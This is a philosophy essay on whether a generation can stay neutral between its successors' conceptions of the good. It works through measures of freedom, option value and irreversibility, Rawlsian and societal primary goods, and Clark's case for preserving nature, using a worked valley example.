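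This isn't a problem for Taylor, because he never set out to be neutral. A defender of neutrality can accept part of his view, since nearly everybody agrees that some things matter more than others. The herder and the planner both think that worship matters more than traffic, and a policy that relied only on such agreement would favor neither of them. But they disagree about whether herding matters more than universities, and whoever decides the valley's future must choose between the two.

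Perhaps the generation could weigh options without ranking them itself, by looking at what people would choose. Sen thinks we cannot separate a person's effective freedom from her own preferences, but this is little help when she hasn't been born. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden instead consider all the preferences that a reasonable person might have in her position. They call an option significant in a set if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Hopping home is not significant if walking is allowed. Neither is the second market town, if no reasonable person cares about the color of the town hall, so the test also solves some of the problem of deciding what counts as a separate option.

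But Jones and Sugden found that the test conflicts with treating all single options alike. Suppose every reasonable person would rather fish for a living than live in a poisoned swamp.

1. Adding fishing to the swamp adds a significant option, so {swamp, fishing} ≻ {swamp}.
2. Neither option offers a choice by itself, so {swamp} ~ {fishing}.
3. Adding the swamp to fishing adds nothing significant, so {fishing} ~ {swamp, fishing}.

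It follows that {swamp, fishing} offers more freedom than itself. To avoid the contradiction, we could reject the second step and say that people who can only fish are freer than people who can only live in a swamp, even though neither group has any choice. Or we could reject the first step and deny that a new and better option always adds freedom. Sugden's argument for this is that if choosing matters because it exercises our faculties, adding an option that is obviously the best may leave people with less to think about. Which step we should reject therefore depends on why choice matters, and conceptions of the good differ on that.

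Pattanaik and Xu (1998) return to the problem in *On Preference and Freedom*, this time using the preferences of reasonable people. One of their rules counts only the options that are best in their set for some reasonable person. If each way of life in the valley is some reasonable person's favorite in its set, draining still wins by four to three. But if no reasonable person would pick the capital over all three of the other towns, the two policies tie. Another rule also excludes any option that every reasonable person would give up for something in the rival set. Suppose that every reasonable person, even those who like fishing best among the rural lives, would rather live in a university town than fish. Fishing then no longer counts, and draining wins by three to two as long as each of the three towns still counted has admirers who would not trade it for a rural life.

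All of this depends on who counts as reasonable, which Jones and Sugden take as given. That is already a problem when the generation is judging its own contemporaries, and a bigger one when it is judging people five hundred years away. Many Europeans in 1500 would not have counted atheists as reasonable. The generation could avoid such mistakes by admitting every possible preference, but then every option is somebody's favorite, and the first of the two rules becomes a simple count again. If the generation is strict, the ranking will depend mostly on which preferences it admits. A defender of openness can accept a list somewhere in between, but can't claim that it was drawn up without relying on anyone's values.

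A more cautious rule, which Barberà and colleagues trace to Foster, ranks one set at least as high as another if everyone on the list considers their best option in the first at least as good as their best option in the second. The rule treats everyone on the list alike, but it yields no ranking in the valley case if the list includes both the herder and the planner.

### What later people may want

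A defender of openness might stop trying to measure freedom and say that options matter because we don't know what later people will want. The economic model for this comes from Kreps (1979), *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, in which a person chooses a set now and an object from that set later. If someone booking a restaurant for next week is sure she will want fish, she gains nothing from a menu that also has steak. If she isn't sure, she may prefer a menu with both to a menu with either alone. As Kreps describes it, a person has a preference for flexibility if she always considers a set at least as good as any of its subsets.

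For the valley, we can replace the diner's possible tastes with possible populations. The value of an option set A is then

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where s ranges over the populations that might live there, p(s) is the probability of each, u(x, s) is how much population s would value option x, and the maximum is over the options in A. In words, we take the best option that each population would find in the set, and average over the populations.

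Suppose there are two possible populations. Assume that herding is the best rural life for both, and that all cities are equally good.

| | Herding | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Value to herders | 10 | 0 |
| Value to city people | 4 | 10 |

If p is the chance that the successors will be herders, the two policies are worth

flooding: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

draining: 0p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p.

Flooding is better if 16p > 6, or p > 0.375. The generation should therefore keep the valley for herders even if it thinks city people are somewhat more likely, because city people would benefit somewhat from herding, while herders would not benefit from a city.

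This measure has real advantages for a defender of openness. Most of the trouble over individuation disappears, since thirty-six more kinds of city would add nothing unless some population preferred one of them. The values in the table belong to later people, not to the generation that decides. The measure also explains why leaving everything open is attractive when it is possible. If the valley could somehow support either herding or a city, it would be worth 10 whatever p was. (Postponing a decision in order to learn more about p would bring a further gain, which the formula leaves out.)

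But someone has to put the two populations on the same scale. A single diner can compare how much she would enjoy fish in one mood and steak in another, but it is much less clear how to compare a herder's 10 with a city person's 10. One even-handed method is to give each population 10 for its favorite option and 0 for its least favorite. City people would then value herding at 0 instead of 4, and flooding would win only if p were above 0.5. Or suppose we keep the original scores, except that the herders belong to a sect that regards a city in the valley as a desecration, and we take them at their word and score it at −100. Flooding would then win if there were just over a 5 percent chance of such people. It may be sensible to give the sect's score less weight, but that is also a judgment about values.

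A related difficulty arises even for one person. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that earlier models of this kind could not distinguish beliefs about future tastes from the tastes themselves. A generation that gives herders an even chance will rank every option set in the same order as a generation that gives them one chance in three but doubles all their scores. If it floods the valley, we can't tell whether it expects herders or cares about them more. Sadowski separates the two by letting choices depend on outside information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, get more definite results than Kreps by letting the person choose among a richer range of things. These methods help identify the weights somebody is using, but they don't show whether a generation should give its possible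 successors those weights.

The probabilities are not neutral either, because the generation can change them. If it drains the valley and brings up its children to love cities, p falls to 0 and draining scores a full 10. Flooding the valley and bringing up herders would score equally well. On this measure, options are valuable because the generation doesn't know what its successors will want, so a generation that settles what they will want no longer needs to keep options open. Barry's astroturf case has the same loophole. If a defender closed it as Clark does, by also giving weight to populations that might have existed, p would no longer be a forecast, and the generation would have to decide how much weight to give to people who will never live.

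It would also need a complete list of options. Someone listing the uses of a valley in 1400 would not have thought of an airfield or a ski resort. Sugden (2010) argues in *Opportunity as mutual advantage* that measures based on the contents of an option set miss open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value. This matters more the further ahead we look. Drained ground might be better or worse than wet ground for some purpose that nobody has imagined, and the table has no row or column for that purpose.

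Finally, the formula assigns each population a single set of preferences. Suppose the valley can still support either use, and that 40 percent of the successors are herders and 60 percent are city people. If they vote for what suits them, they will build a city, with an average value of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. If their ancestors had left them only herding, the average would have been 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. So the larger option set is worse, contrary to Kreps's condition. Dekel and colleagues allow a person to prefer commitment in some circumstances, but here the problem is that the herders are outvoted, not that anyone is worried about her own future choices. For any share of herders between 37.5 and 50 percent, a generation that expected such a vote and cared only about the average would leave its successors fewer options. The majority could fairly complain that the decision should have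 been theirs.

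## The value of waiting and who bears its cost

Keeping an option open gives people time to find out whether they want it. Economists call this benefit "option value", the extra value of delaying an irreversible decision when people may learn something relevant in the meantime. Someone can accept that waiting has this value without believing that freedom is good in itself or that forests are better than cities.

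*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about nature. *Preserving value in the face of climate change* (Westeren, 2025) recounts one of Arrow and Fisher's examples, a redwood forest that people could either log or preserve. Logging can be a mistake even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, if people are likely to wish soon afterward that they could undo it. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) makes a similar argument about business investment. According to *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), Dixit and Pindyck's result holds when an investment is irreversible, its returns are uncertain, and waiting will resolve the uncertainty.

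Waiting has value when a decision is irreversible but can be delayed, and something may be learned before the delay ends. In Westeren's example, a student has two weeks to accept an offer to do a graduate degree in philosophy. The university doesn't refund fees, and next week's government budget may cut philosophers' salaries by 20 percent. Even if the degree looks worthwhile today, she should wait for the budget. She would have no reason to wait if the fees were refundable, the deadline were today, or no news were coming.

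### The valley in two periods

Suppose the forest in the valley is still standing, and consider only the present generation and its successors. If the present generation clears the forest, the new houses are worth 20 to it, and the city that grows from them is worth 40 to its successors. If it waits, it gets nothing. The forest will be worth either 100 or nothing to the successors, and they will know which before they have to decide whether to clear it. The present generation knows only the probability, p, that the forest will be worth 100.

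The successors will keep a forest worth 100, but they will clear a worthless one and build a city worth 40. The two policies are therefore worth

clearing now: 20 + 40 = 60

waiting: 100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p.

Waiting is better if p is more than one third. If p is 0.4, waiting is worth 64.

To see how much of this comes from learning, suppose that the successors had to choose without any news. Keeping the forest would be worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, and a city would also be worth 40, so waiting would be worth only 40. The news adds the other 24. In general,

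value of learning = E[max(forest, city)] − max(E[forest], E[city]),

where E is the average over what the forest may turn out to be worth. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, show that this difference is never negative. People who get news can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

Arrow and Fisher's option value is this 24, but Dixit and Pindyck's is only 4. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the first is the value of learning for people who have already decided to wait. The second is how much people gain from being able to wait and learn instead of having to choose now or never. They get 64 if they can wait, but at most 60, by clearing, if they can't. Both measures lead to the same choice, so economists who disagree about a forest's option value may still agree about what to do with it.

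Even a small option value can change a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe a study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand that compared preservation, light use and permanent farming or plantations on four plots over three periods. When the researchers ignored what managers might learn later, the best plan was to develop one of the inner plots, which halved the local parkland. Taking that learning into account made it best to preserve the plot, although the option value was only 1.6 percent of the total.

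### What there is to learn

Westeren describes three things people might learn about something they were going to let go. They may find a new use for it, as when the sap of a neglected tree turns out to be good for batteries. They may come to want it because their preferences have changed. Or they may discover that it was valuable all along and that earlier people undervalued it. He argues that standard economic models leave out this last possibility because they measure value by people's preferences.

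Westeren calls his argument ecumenical because readers can reject some of these sources of option value but would find it difficult to reject them all. This shows that waiting has some option value, but not that it has enough to outweigh what is lost by delaying. Suppose the 40 percent chance that the forest will be worth 100 is made up of 10 points for new uses, 20 for changed preferences and 10 for value that people overlook today. Someone who doesn't believe in overlooked value would put p at 0.3. Waiting would then be worth 58, and she would clear the valley. Her neighbor, who accepts all three sources, would wait. They disagree only about whether things can be valuable regardless of what anyone prefers.

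All these discoveries would be bad news for clearing, and only possible bad news for the irreversible choice can justify waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states this as a rule for investors. They should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the project is a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the valley, delay would lose 20. Clearing has a 0.4 chance of being a mistake, and the mistake would lose 60, the difference between a forest worth 100 and a city worth 40. The expected loss from a mistake is therefore 0.4 × 60 = 24, which is more than the 20 lost by delay, so the present generation should wait.

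The chance of learning something that favors clearing the forest makes no difference to this calculation. Suppose everyone knew that the forest would be worth 30, and the only question was whether the city would be worth 40 or 400. The successors would build the city either way, so the present generation would lose 20 by waiting and nobody would gain anything.

The rule works the same way against a law that would protect the forest forever, so it isn't biased toward forests. For the law, the bad news would be that the forest is worthless, which has a probability of 0.6 and would mean that the successors lose a city worth 40. Since 0.6 × 40 is also 24, anyone who refuses to clear the valley because of option value has an equally strong reason not to pass the law, though the two figures match only because p is 0.4. The law might still be justified if delaying it caused a loss greater than 24,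 for instance because loggers were about to move in.

However, the rule gives a lot of weight to unlikely but very high values. If the forest were certain to be worth 40, there would be nothing to learn. A 40 percent chance of 100 has the same average but makes learning worth 24, and a 10 percent chance of 400 makes it worth 36. People can therefore change the decision by claiming that the forest might be worth a very large amount, even if hardly anyone believes them.

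Learning has no value, however, to people who are certain, for whom p is 0 or 1. The woman who holds the valley sacred has no doubt that it must stay as it is, so she would rather have the law than wait to learn more. The argument for waiting assumes that the generation should be unsure what the forest is worth. She does not accept that assumption, although the argument does not assume that her conception of the good is worse than anyone else's.

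It also assumes that the uncertainty will be resolved. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that people gain nothing by waiting if they cannot resolve their ignorance. Chemists can test whether a tree's sap works in batteries, but people may never settle whether wild land has worth apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. If the successors have only an even chance of getting an answer in time, learning is worth 12 instead of 24, and the present generation should clear the forest.

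### What delay costs, and to whom

A firm that postpones an investment usually both bears the cost of waiting and collects the benefit. In the valley, the present generation gives up 20, and its successors can expect 64 instead of 40. Adding these figures treats the two generations as a single investor, even though the people who go without houses will not be there to enjoy the forest.

Suppose that the present generation is badly housed, and that someone thinks its needs should count for 50% more. She values what it loses by waiting at 30 instead of 20. Clearing now is then worth 30 + 40 = 70, so waiting is better only if p is more than one half. At p = 0.4, waiting is still worth 64, so she would clear the valley. She agrees with everyone else about the odds and about what the successors would get, but she gives more weight to hardship today.

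Discounting has a similar effect. Economists usually give later benefits less weight than present ones, because unspent resources can earn interest. Westeren does the same, except for things that nobody can value in money. If the successors decide 30 years from now and p = 0.4, a discount rate of just over 0.6 percent a year is enough to make clearing better. At 3 percent a year, waiting is better only if p is above 0.8. So an economist who discounts the value of the forest and a pluralist who refuses to may reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

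The figures also depend on what counts as a benefit. The example assigns the present generation no benefit from a standing forest. If people's walks in the forest are worth 5, delay costs only 15, and waiting is better whenever p is more than one quarter. Someone who cares about the forest's animals for their own sake might add more. In the Thai study, the benefits of preservation included erosion control, tourism and forest products, and the researchers allowed for the extra value that a viable elephant population would bring to the park. Adding a large figure for the elephants' own welfare might have raised the option value.

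The value of waiting also depends on whose later valuations count. So far, the example has assumed that the successors keep the forest whenever it is worth 100. But they might clear it anyway, because they are in a hurry or because people who don't care for forests outvote those who do. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 64 − 24q, which is less than 60 once q is more than one sixth. (It would be worth still less if the successors might use the valley to harm people.) The present generation might think the successors had made a mistake, while the successors thought they had chosen what they wanted, so someone has to decide whose judgment counts before calculating q.

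This separates the two reasons for keeping options open. A generation that fears its own errors should wait only if its successors are likely enough to do better. A generation that waits out of respect for its successors can accept that they may choose badly, but the 24 isn't its main reason for waiting, and it may think it should wait even when the sum favors clearing.

Waiting can also go on for a long time. If the news doesn't arrive, the successors will face much the same choice and may also decide to wait. If three generations each give up 20, they lose 60 in total, as much as they would have lost by clearing a valuable forest. None of them gets any houses, even though each may have had a good reason to wait.

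### What counts as irreversible

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) asks what people mean when they say that something is "gone forever". He discusses an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which people should pay a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while they acquire information. But time runs in only one direction, so almost every choice is irreversible in some respect. If the present generation waits, some of its members will die without ever having had a decent house. Anyone who calls the loss of the forest irreversible and the loss of the houses merely a cost therefore needs to justify the difference.

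One justification for waiting is that it leaves people more flexible, since they can still build later but can't bring an old forest back. Another is that the forest is unique, so no number of houses could make up for its loss. These claims are different, because a generation might have good reason to stay flexible about a dull piece of land, or to mourn a forest even though there was nothing left to learn about it. But even the argument from flexibility depends on counting a house for a grandchild as a replacement for the one her grandmother never had, while not counting a young forest as a replacement for an old one.

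Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, reply to the objection that every decision is irreversible. They ask whether people can repair a decision's consequences. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month. If he builds too large a factory, the mistake takes longer to correct, but it hardly matters to the economy as a whole. Their main example is the geysers in Yellowstone National Park. A power company could use the hot water underground to generate electricity, but this would in time stop the geysers permanently. If Congress protects the geysers instead, a later Congress can still allow the power plant.

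This is a sensible distinction, but whether people have repaired something depends partly on what they wanted from it. Fisher and Krutilla accept that a restored landscape would satisfy many visitors. They say their argument is powerful where people highly value authenticity, and compare such people to art collectors, who will pay far less for a painting if they merely suspect a forgery. In the valley, a hiker who wants shade and birdsong might be content with trees planted 60 years ago, which would make the loss reversible for the hiker. It would still be irreversible for the woman who holds the valley sacred, however well the new trees grew.

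Irreversible losses can also occur outside nature, even if Clark is right that losses of nature tend to be irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla compare the extinction of a species to the dying out of an art or craft, since both leave a society with fewer options. They appeal to what they call a central postulate of welfare economics, that expanding choice is a gain and reducing it is a loss. But the extra option made the herders worse off when city people outvoted them, so this postulate needs defending too.

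Westeren offers a way to set priorities. He thinks there is a strong reason to keep the last remaining steppe, because future people may care about whatever makes steppes distinctive. The reason is weaker if steppes matter for the awe they inspire and another landscape would inspire just as much. But applying this requires someone to judge how different two landscapes are, and people disagree about that in much the same way as the herder and the planner disagreed about towns and pastures.

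Westeren admits that we can't leave all such choices to future generations, but suggests that preserving a diverse range of things may be the best way "to stay as neutral as we can". His argument relies on predictions, such as that people's preferences will change and that they will go on having different conceptions of the good. He says it does not assume diversity is good in itself. That seems right, since someone who hopes that everyone will eventually share one faith can still predict that they won't. But his predictions don't determine how much to spend on a steppe rather than on a hospital, and he doesn't claim that they do.

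### When present options use up later ones

In the valley, the present generation gives something up so that later generations will have more options. With climate change, people alive today can keep their own options open by using up those of later generations. In 2021, the German Constitutional Court ruled against part of the country's climate legislation. Schmidt reports that the court argued the legislation left too much of the emissions reduction to the future, violating an "intertemporal protection of freedom" that the constitution requires.

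Suppose a country can emit only 100 more units of greenhouse gases if it is to meet its climate target. Under a weak limit that lets people emit 80 of them in the next ten years, they can go on driving, flying and heating their houses much as before. Everyone who comes later has to share the remaining 20, and may have to give up some of these things very quickly. A strict limit today would close some options for people now alive but leave more for later people. Someone who considered only the present would think the weak limit kept options open.

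Option value alone doesn't settle whether to cut emissions now or later, because both choices involve something irreversible. A government that delays can avoid spending money it couldn't recover on power plants and railways that may turn out to be unnecessary, but the emissions are also hard to undo. Mäler and Fisher cite a calculation that if people keep burning fossil fuels as usual for several more decades, the concentration of carbon dioxide will still be well over twice its present level after a thousand years. Waiting until we know more could therefore mean delaying either the construction or the emissions.

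To choose between them, the government has to compare the cost of unnecessary railways with the harm from a warmer climate, and decide how much of either people should bear now. It can do this without deciding whether a life with cars is better than a life without them, but it still has to decide how much freedom today's drivers, who can vote, should give up for people who haven't been born.

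## Goods said to be useful whatever one values

A generation could try to avoid deciding between herding and cities by leaving its successors useful goods rather than a particular way of life. Savings, schools and a working government are useful to herders and city people alike, so nobody has to guess which of them will live in the valley. The case for leaving these goods also seems neutral, because it relies only on their being useful, not on any view of what people should use them for. The best-known list of such goods is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Within two years, critics were arguing that the list was biased.

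### Primary goods and their critics

Rawls's primary goods are things we can presume a rational person wants, whatever else she wants, because they normally help with any plan of life. Some of these goods depend directly on how a society arranges its institutions. They include legal rights, freedom, opportunities, money, and what Rawls calls the social bases of self-respect (the conditions that let people think their lives are worthwhile). Other primary goods, such as health and vigor, depend more on luck.

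The list matters in Rawls's original position, where a "veil of ignorance" hides people's conceptions of the good from them. Someone who doesn't know whether she is a Catholic or a surfer can't bargain for churches or beaches, but Rawls thought she would still want more liberty and income. The list also gives us a way to compare people's shares. Clark explains that Rawls wanted all-purpose goods for this because measuring shares in basketballs would treat people who don't care for basketball as having a weaker claim to live in their own way.

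"Useful whatever one values" can mean several things, however. Let u(w) be how well a way of life goes when its followers have an amount w of some good. Someone who calls the good useful to everybody might be claiming any of the following:

- Some use: for every way of life, some amount of the good is better than none.
- No harm: for every way of life, u(w) never falls as w rises.
- Equal use: the same increase in w raises u(w) equally for every way of life.

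Water is useful to everyone, but a flood does harm, and an extra bucket is more useful to a rice farmer than to a monk.

Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls in 1973, denied that primary goods are equally useful to everyone. In his view, they help people carry out individual plans but are less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, summarizes this as a charge of bias against conceptions of the good that depend on social relationships. People who hold such a conception may find, once the veil of ignorance is lifted, that they have agreed to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

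Suppose ten successors in the valley inherit 10 units of money each. A painter can rent a studio for 10, whatever the other nine do. Someone who thinks shared farming is the best life needs a barn that costs 100, so she can't live as she wants unless all the others join her. The two have the same primary goods, but the painter can do much more with hers.

Adina Schwartz, also writing in 1973, attacked the assumption that more wealth does no harm. As Piper reports her argument, a society built on a preference for more wealth over less would be unacceptable to a person who discovered that she was a socialist. Rawls had already pointed out that nobody is obliged to take a larger share than she wants. That reply works for someone who only wants less for herself, but the socialist would still have to live under institutions designed for people who want more money, even if she gave all of hers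 away.

Rawls replied to his critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) that people who want primary goods needn't be individualists, because wealth is just command over useful means, and churches and other associations need it as much as individuals do. On this view, the ten successors could pool their money and buy the barn. He also argued that if a way of life couldn't win followers under equal freedom and mutual toleration, we should question whether it was viable and whether its passing was a loss.

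The point about associations helps people who need only willing companions, but not those whose ideal involves everyone, including people who would rather do something else. The test of viability also works much less well between generations than within one. A way of life may die out because free people tried it and preferred something else, or because earlier generations used up what it needed. For example, if nobody herds in the drained valley, we learn nothing about whether herding was worth keeping.

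Piper identifies an assumption behind these objections, which she calls the continuity thesis. The critics take the people in the original position to be mature persons who will go on to live in the society they choose, and who can anticipate and regret things. Rawls came to describe these people as artificial figures in a thought experiment, so nobody actually steps out from behind the veil and discovers that she is a socialist. Defenders of open futures can't use this reply, because the people who receive a bequest are real and have to live with what their ancestors chose.

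In his later work, Rawls also changed the basis of the list, defining primary goods as what citizens need as free and equal persons who can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He accepted that people would recognize this conception of the person as liberal, but he confined it to politics. A believer can therefore find it unthinkable to live without her faith, provided she accepts that someone who converts, as Saul did on the road to Damascus, keeps the same rights as before.

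This makes the list easier to defend but less neutral. It no longer rests on what any rational person would want, and a society that assigns rights by religion or rank would reject the premise about citizens. In his 1988 paper, Rawls also says it is a misunderstanding to think that liberals must rely on means alone. He treats primary goods as one of five ideas of the good in his theory, which also include the political virtues.

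### A list for whole societies

MacAskill extends the idea from persons to societies. In his essay on viatopia, he proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people aimed for. His examples are material abundance, knowledge and technology, enough coordination to prevent war and other negative-sum competition (contests in which the participants together lose more than they gain), gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

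The extension makes the claim harder to defend, because a hermit can refuse extra income but can't avoid the abundance of the society around him. "Whatever futures" is also a stronger condition than Rawls's "normally", which allows exceptions.

We can test the list against three imaginary groups among the valley's successors. The ascetics are an order of monks who think that owning and wanting little is part of living well. The agrarians want to work their own land, with tools they can mend themselves, in villages where neighbors depend on one another. The third group supports degrowth, the view that rich societies should deliberately use less energy and material and share what they have more equally.

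| | Ascetic | Agrarian | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Enough, but not more | Enough, but not more | Enough for all, but not more |
| Scientific knowledge | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Technological capability | Mostly unneeded | Partly harmful | Partly harmful |
| Avoiding war | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Gains from trade | Useful in small amounts | Harmful beyond a point | Harmful beyond a point |
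| Low risk of extinction | Useful | Useful | Useful |

Abundance has some use for all of them, since even monks need food, but it can also do harm. The agrarians have the most definite complaint. If factories in the next valley can make food for almost nothing, nobody needs the agrarians' harvest, and they think being needed is part of what makes the work good. Supporters of degrowth might welcome abundant free time, but abundant goods are close to what they are trying to prevent.

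MacAskill could respond with an argument he credits to the technologist Eric Drexler. Drexler argues that with AI producing so much, people could all get vastly more of what they want by working together, and that for most people, achieving this abundance would matter more than the size of their share. A society that rich could give the monks a valley and hardly miss it, and could leave the forest alone for the woman who holds it sacred. This seems to me the best case for putting abundance on the list, because even people who want very little for themselves often want land that others would like to use.

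It works less well for the other two groups. The agrarians would get their land, but as a kind of reserve, maintained by people who had no use for their grain. Supporters of degrowth want to change the whole society, so no share of the abundance would satisfy them.

MacAskill lists knowledge and technology as a single item, but it helps to separate them. Agrarians benefit from knowing what causes potato blight, monks need medicine for their infirmary, and supporters of degrowth base much of their case on climate science. Technological capability is more divisive because people who choose not to use a machine can still be affected by those who do. For example, a farmer who refuses to buy a driverless harvester still has to sell at prices set by farmers who own one.

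Capability can also conflict with low risk. MacAskill asks whether we should accelerate AI to cure disease and reach abundance, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He uses this question against protopians, but his own list of societal primary goods includes reasons to go faster and reasons to go slower, and he doesn't weight them. Tristan Katz, a commenter, thinks the priority must be to delay superintelligence until it is safe. Someone with a sick child might disagree, and both could cite the list in support.

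The ability to avoid war comes closer than most of the other items to being useful whatever one values. Soldiers rob monasteries and trample crops, and a country that shrinks its economy alone has reason to worry about better-armed neighbors. The rest of the item, about negative-sum competition, is more controversial. When two companies spend heavily to outsell each other, a supporter of degrowth may see waste, while a planner may think they are giving people better products. It also matters who does the coordinating, because people who are good at it can work together against a monastery. Another commenter, David Mathers, noticed that the essay doesn't cover concentrations of power or wealth.

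Trade is useful to monks who sell cheese and buy candles. Agrarians may want some trade too, but cheap imported grain can ruin them, and supporters of degrowth want fewer goods shipped around the world. Trade becomes more attractive if it includes bargains between people with different values, like the deals Ord discusses that would divide the galaxies between worldviews. For example, city people might agree to leave one valley alone if the monks stopped objecting to building in another.

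But some people have little to bargain with, sometimes because of their conception of the good. Suppose the valley is for sale and a developer offers 50. The monks care about it more than he does, but they have given away nearly everything they owned and can offer only 5, so the developer gets it. Ord argues more generally, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, that markets without failures reach a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that such a state could be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion.

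Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, although a few sects look forward to the end of the world. People agree less once "catastrophe" includes an unrecoverable collapse or a dystopia, as it does in Ord's definition of existential security. If civilization lost electricity forever, an agrarian would mourn the people who died in the collapse, but might not mind how the survivors lived afterward. A supporter of degrowth might consider an economy that could never stop growing a dystopia.

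So four goods pass all three tests: having enough to live on, scientific knowledge, peace, and a low risk that everyone dies. Defenders of the longer list could say that its goods need only serve most ways of life, much as Rawls says primary goods are "normally" useful. But then they have to count ways of life, and the result depends on how they divide them. A planner who distinguishes forty kinds of city, for example, will find that abundance serves nearly all the ways of life on his list.

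### Clark's argument for preserving what only some people value

A generation could hand on everything on either list and still leave a world in which nothing grows wild. Clark calls this the Horrible World. Its people meet all their biological needs with technology, live under otherwise just institutions, and have an adequate range of lives to choose from. But the forests, rivers and species that many people's pursuits depend on today no longer exist. Her argument that it would be unjust to leave them such a world goes roughly like this:

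1. To stay neutral between conceptions of the good, liberals measure what people are owed in all-purpose means.
2. Wild places and species are not all-purpose means. Many plans of life don't need them, and some go better if people develop them.
3. A generation can therefore give its successors everything it owes them by this measure and leave them no wild places.
4. Some pursuits require particular natural things. If those are gone for good, the pursuits become impossible and not merely unpopular.
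5. The reason for using a neutral measure was to let people live by whatever reasonable conception of the good they came to hold.
6. A generation that makes some of these conceptions impossible to live by defeats that purpose.
7. A neutral policy must therefore also preserve the natural things that such pursuits require, even though only some people value them.

Clark thinks people who can no longer watch birds have lost a possible way of living, even if virtual reality makes them just as happy. This argument doesn't imply that life among wild things is better than other lives.

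Her third step follows from what liberals have written about justice between generations. Rawls asked each generation to save only as much as its successors need to keep just institutions running. Others, including Steve Vanderheiden and Tim Hayward, would add a fair share of "ecological space", the productive land and water that people need to supply their resources and absorb their waste. Clark replies that a generation could keep to its fair share and still destroy a particular place. For example, it might use only its share of a river, but use the stretch where the last snail darters (a small fish) live.

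Ronald Dworkin discussed a dispute between people who wanted to build a useful dam and people who wanted to save the snail darter. He treated it as a conflict between equally valid preferences, which some democratic procedure should settle. Clark's 100-acre forest shrinks through such procedures, losing an acre with each fair vote. Some of the damage comes too late for anyone responsible to notice. A person not yet born may want to live on her ancestors' Fijian island after the sea has covered it. People alive today can make that impossible without giving up any of their own pursuits.

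The fourth step is the hardest to defend. It relies on Clark's contrast between a would-be samurai, who can still try to persuade others to join him, and a birdwatcher with no birds to watch, whom she compares to someone who wants to live among dinosaurs.

The samurai may not be so well off. He can practice with a sword, but if being a samurai means serving a lord in a society that honors warriors, he can't do it alone, and at present he can't do it at all. A defender of the contrast might reply that people could rebuild such a society if enough of them wanted to, whereas enthusiasm alone won't bring back an extinct bird. This seems right, though it makes the difference one of degree. Clark considers the objection that a determined birdwatcher might devote her life to reviving extinct species, or settle for virtual birds.

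These doubts are partly about how finely to describe a way of life, and the choice of description determines how much the developers may build. Clark leaves that choice open, suspecting only that the answer lies somewhere between being outside and skiing at one resort. If what people need is to walk under trees, two acres of her forest might be enough, and the citizens could clear the other 98. If they need to walk for an hour without seeing a building, they might need 60 acres. The vote that reduced the forest from 60 acres to 59 would then wrong later people, although the 40 votes before it did not. And if they need to know the forest as their grandparents knew it, clearing even the first acre would wrong them.

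The last step has another difficulty, which a better description would not remove. If people today must keep the forest because somebody may one day need it, every later generation must keep it for the same reason. Building in the valley would then remain possible forever, but no generation could do it without wronging the next. People who need the forest could live by their values, while people who need a city in this particular valley would have an option they must never use.

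Clark could reply that hardly anyone needs a city to be in one particular valley, because cities can be built elsewhere. That is probably true of most people who want cities. But it is a claim about which conceptions of the good people are likely to hold, and it doesn't help a sect whose holy city had to stand in that valley. The duty she describes is neutral, or nearly so, in its justification, but its effects still favor some conceptions of the good over others.

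It could also become very expensive. Clark says her analysis might extend to works of art, temples and churches, because people's projects can depend on these too. The same reasoning seems to apply to languages, which are hard to revive if the last speaker dies before anyone has written them down. No generation can afford to preserve everything that some later person might need, so each has to choose what to preserve.

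### Choosing what to hand on

Brian Barry selects these goods by appealing to equal opportunity across generations. According to the course notes *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, he argues that we owe later people the opportunity to live good lives as they understand them, so we must leave conditions that can sustain a wide range of conceptions of the good. He rejects the alternative of providing what we think a good life requires as presumptuous and unfair, because the ability to form one's own conception of the good life is essential to human beings.

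We can't imagine those conceptions in detail, but Barry thinks we can know some of what they will require. Later people will need adequate food, clean drinking water, clothing, housing, health care and education. This is close to what was left of MacAskill's list. But Barry adds that later people must be able to live in a world where nature is not completely subordinate to consumers' satisfaction.

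Opportunity can justify this addition if some later people are likely to want such a world, and the argument is then much like Clark's. Barry's horror at people who are content with plastic trees relies on his view that it is better for people to care about living things. A strict believer in opportunity would have no complaint if those people had one real woodland that none of them ever visited, but Barry would presumably still think something had gone wrong with them. I doubt he could get this judgment from equal opportunity alone.

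The environmental philosopher Mark Sagoff would accept such a judgment, since he thinks we should openly hand on what is good. What later people want will depend partly on what we leave them, so we can't use their wants to decide what to leave. Children who grow up among plastic trees may come to like them. On Sagoff's approach, a generation would keep the forest because old forests are worth having, and would give that as its reason. Clark lists Sagoff among the writers who conclude that followers of Rawls cannot easily accommodate environmental concerns.

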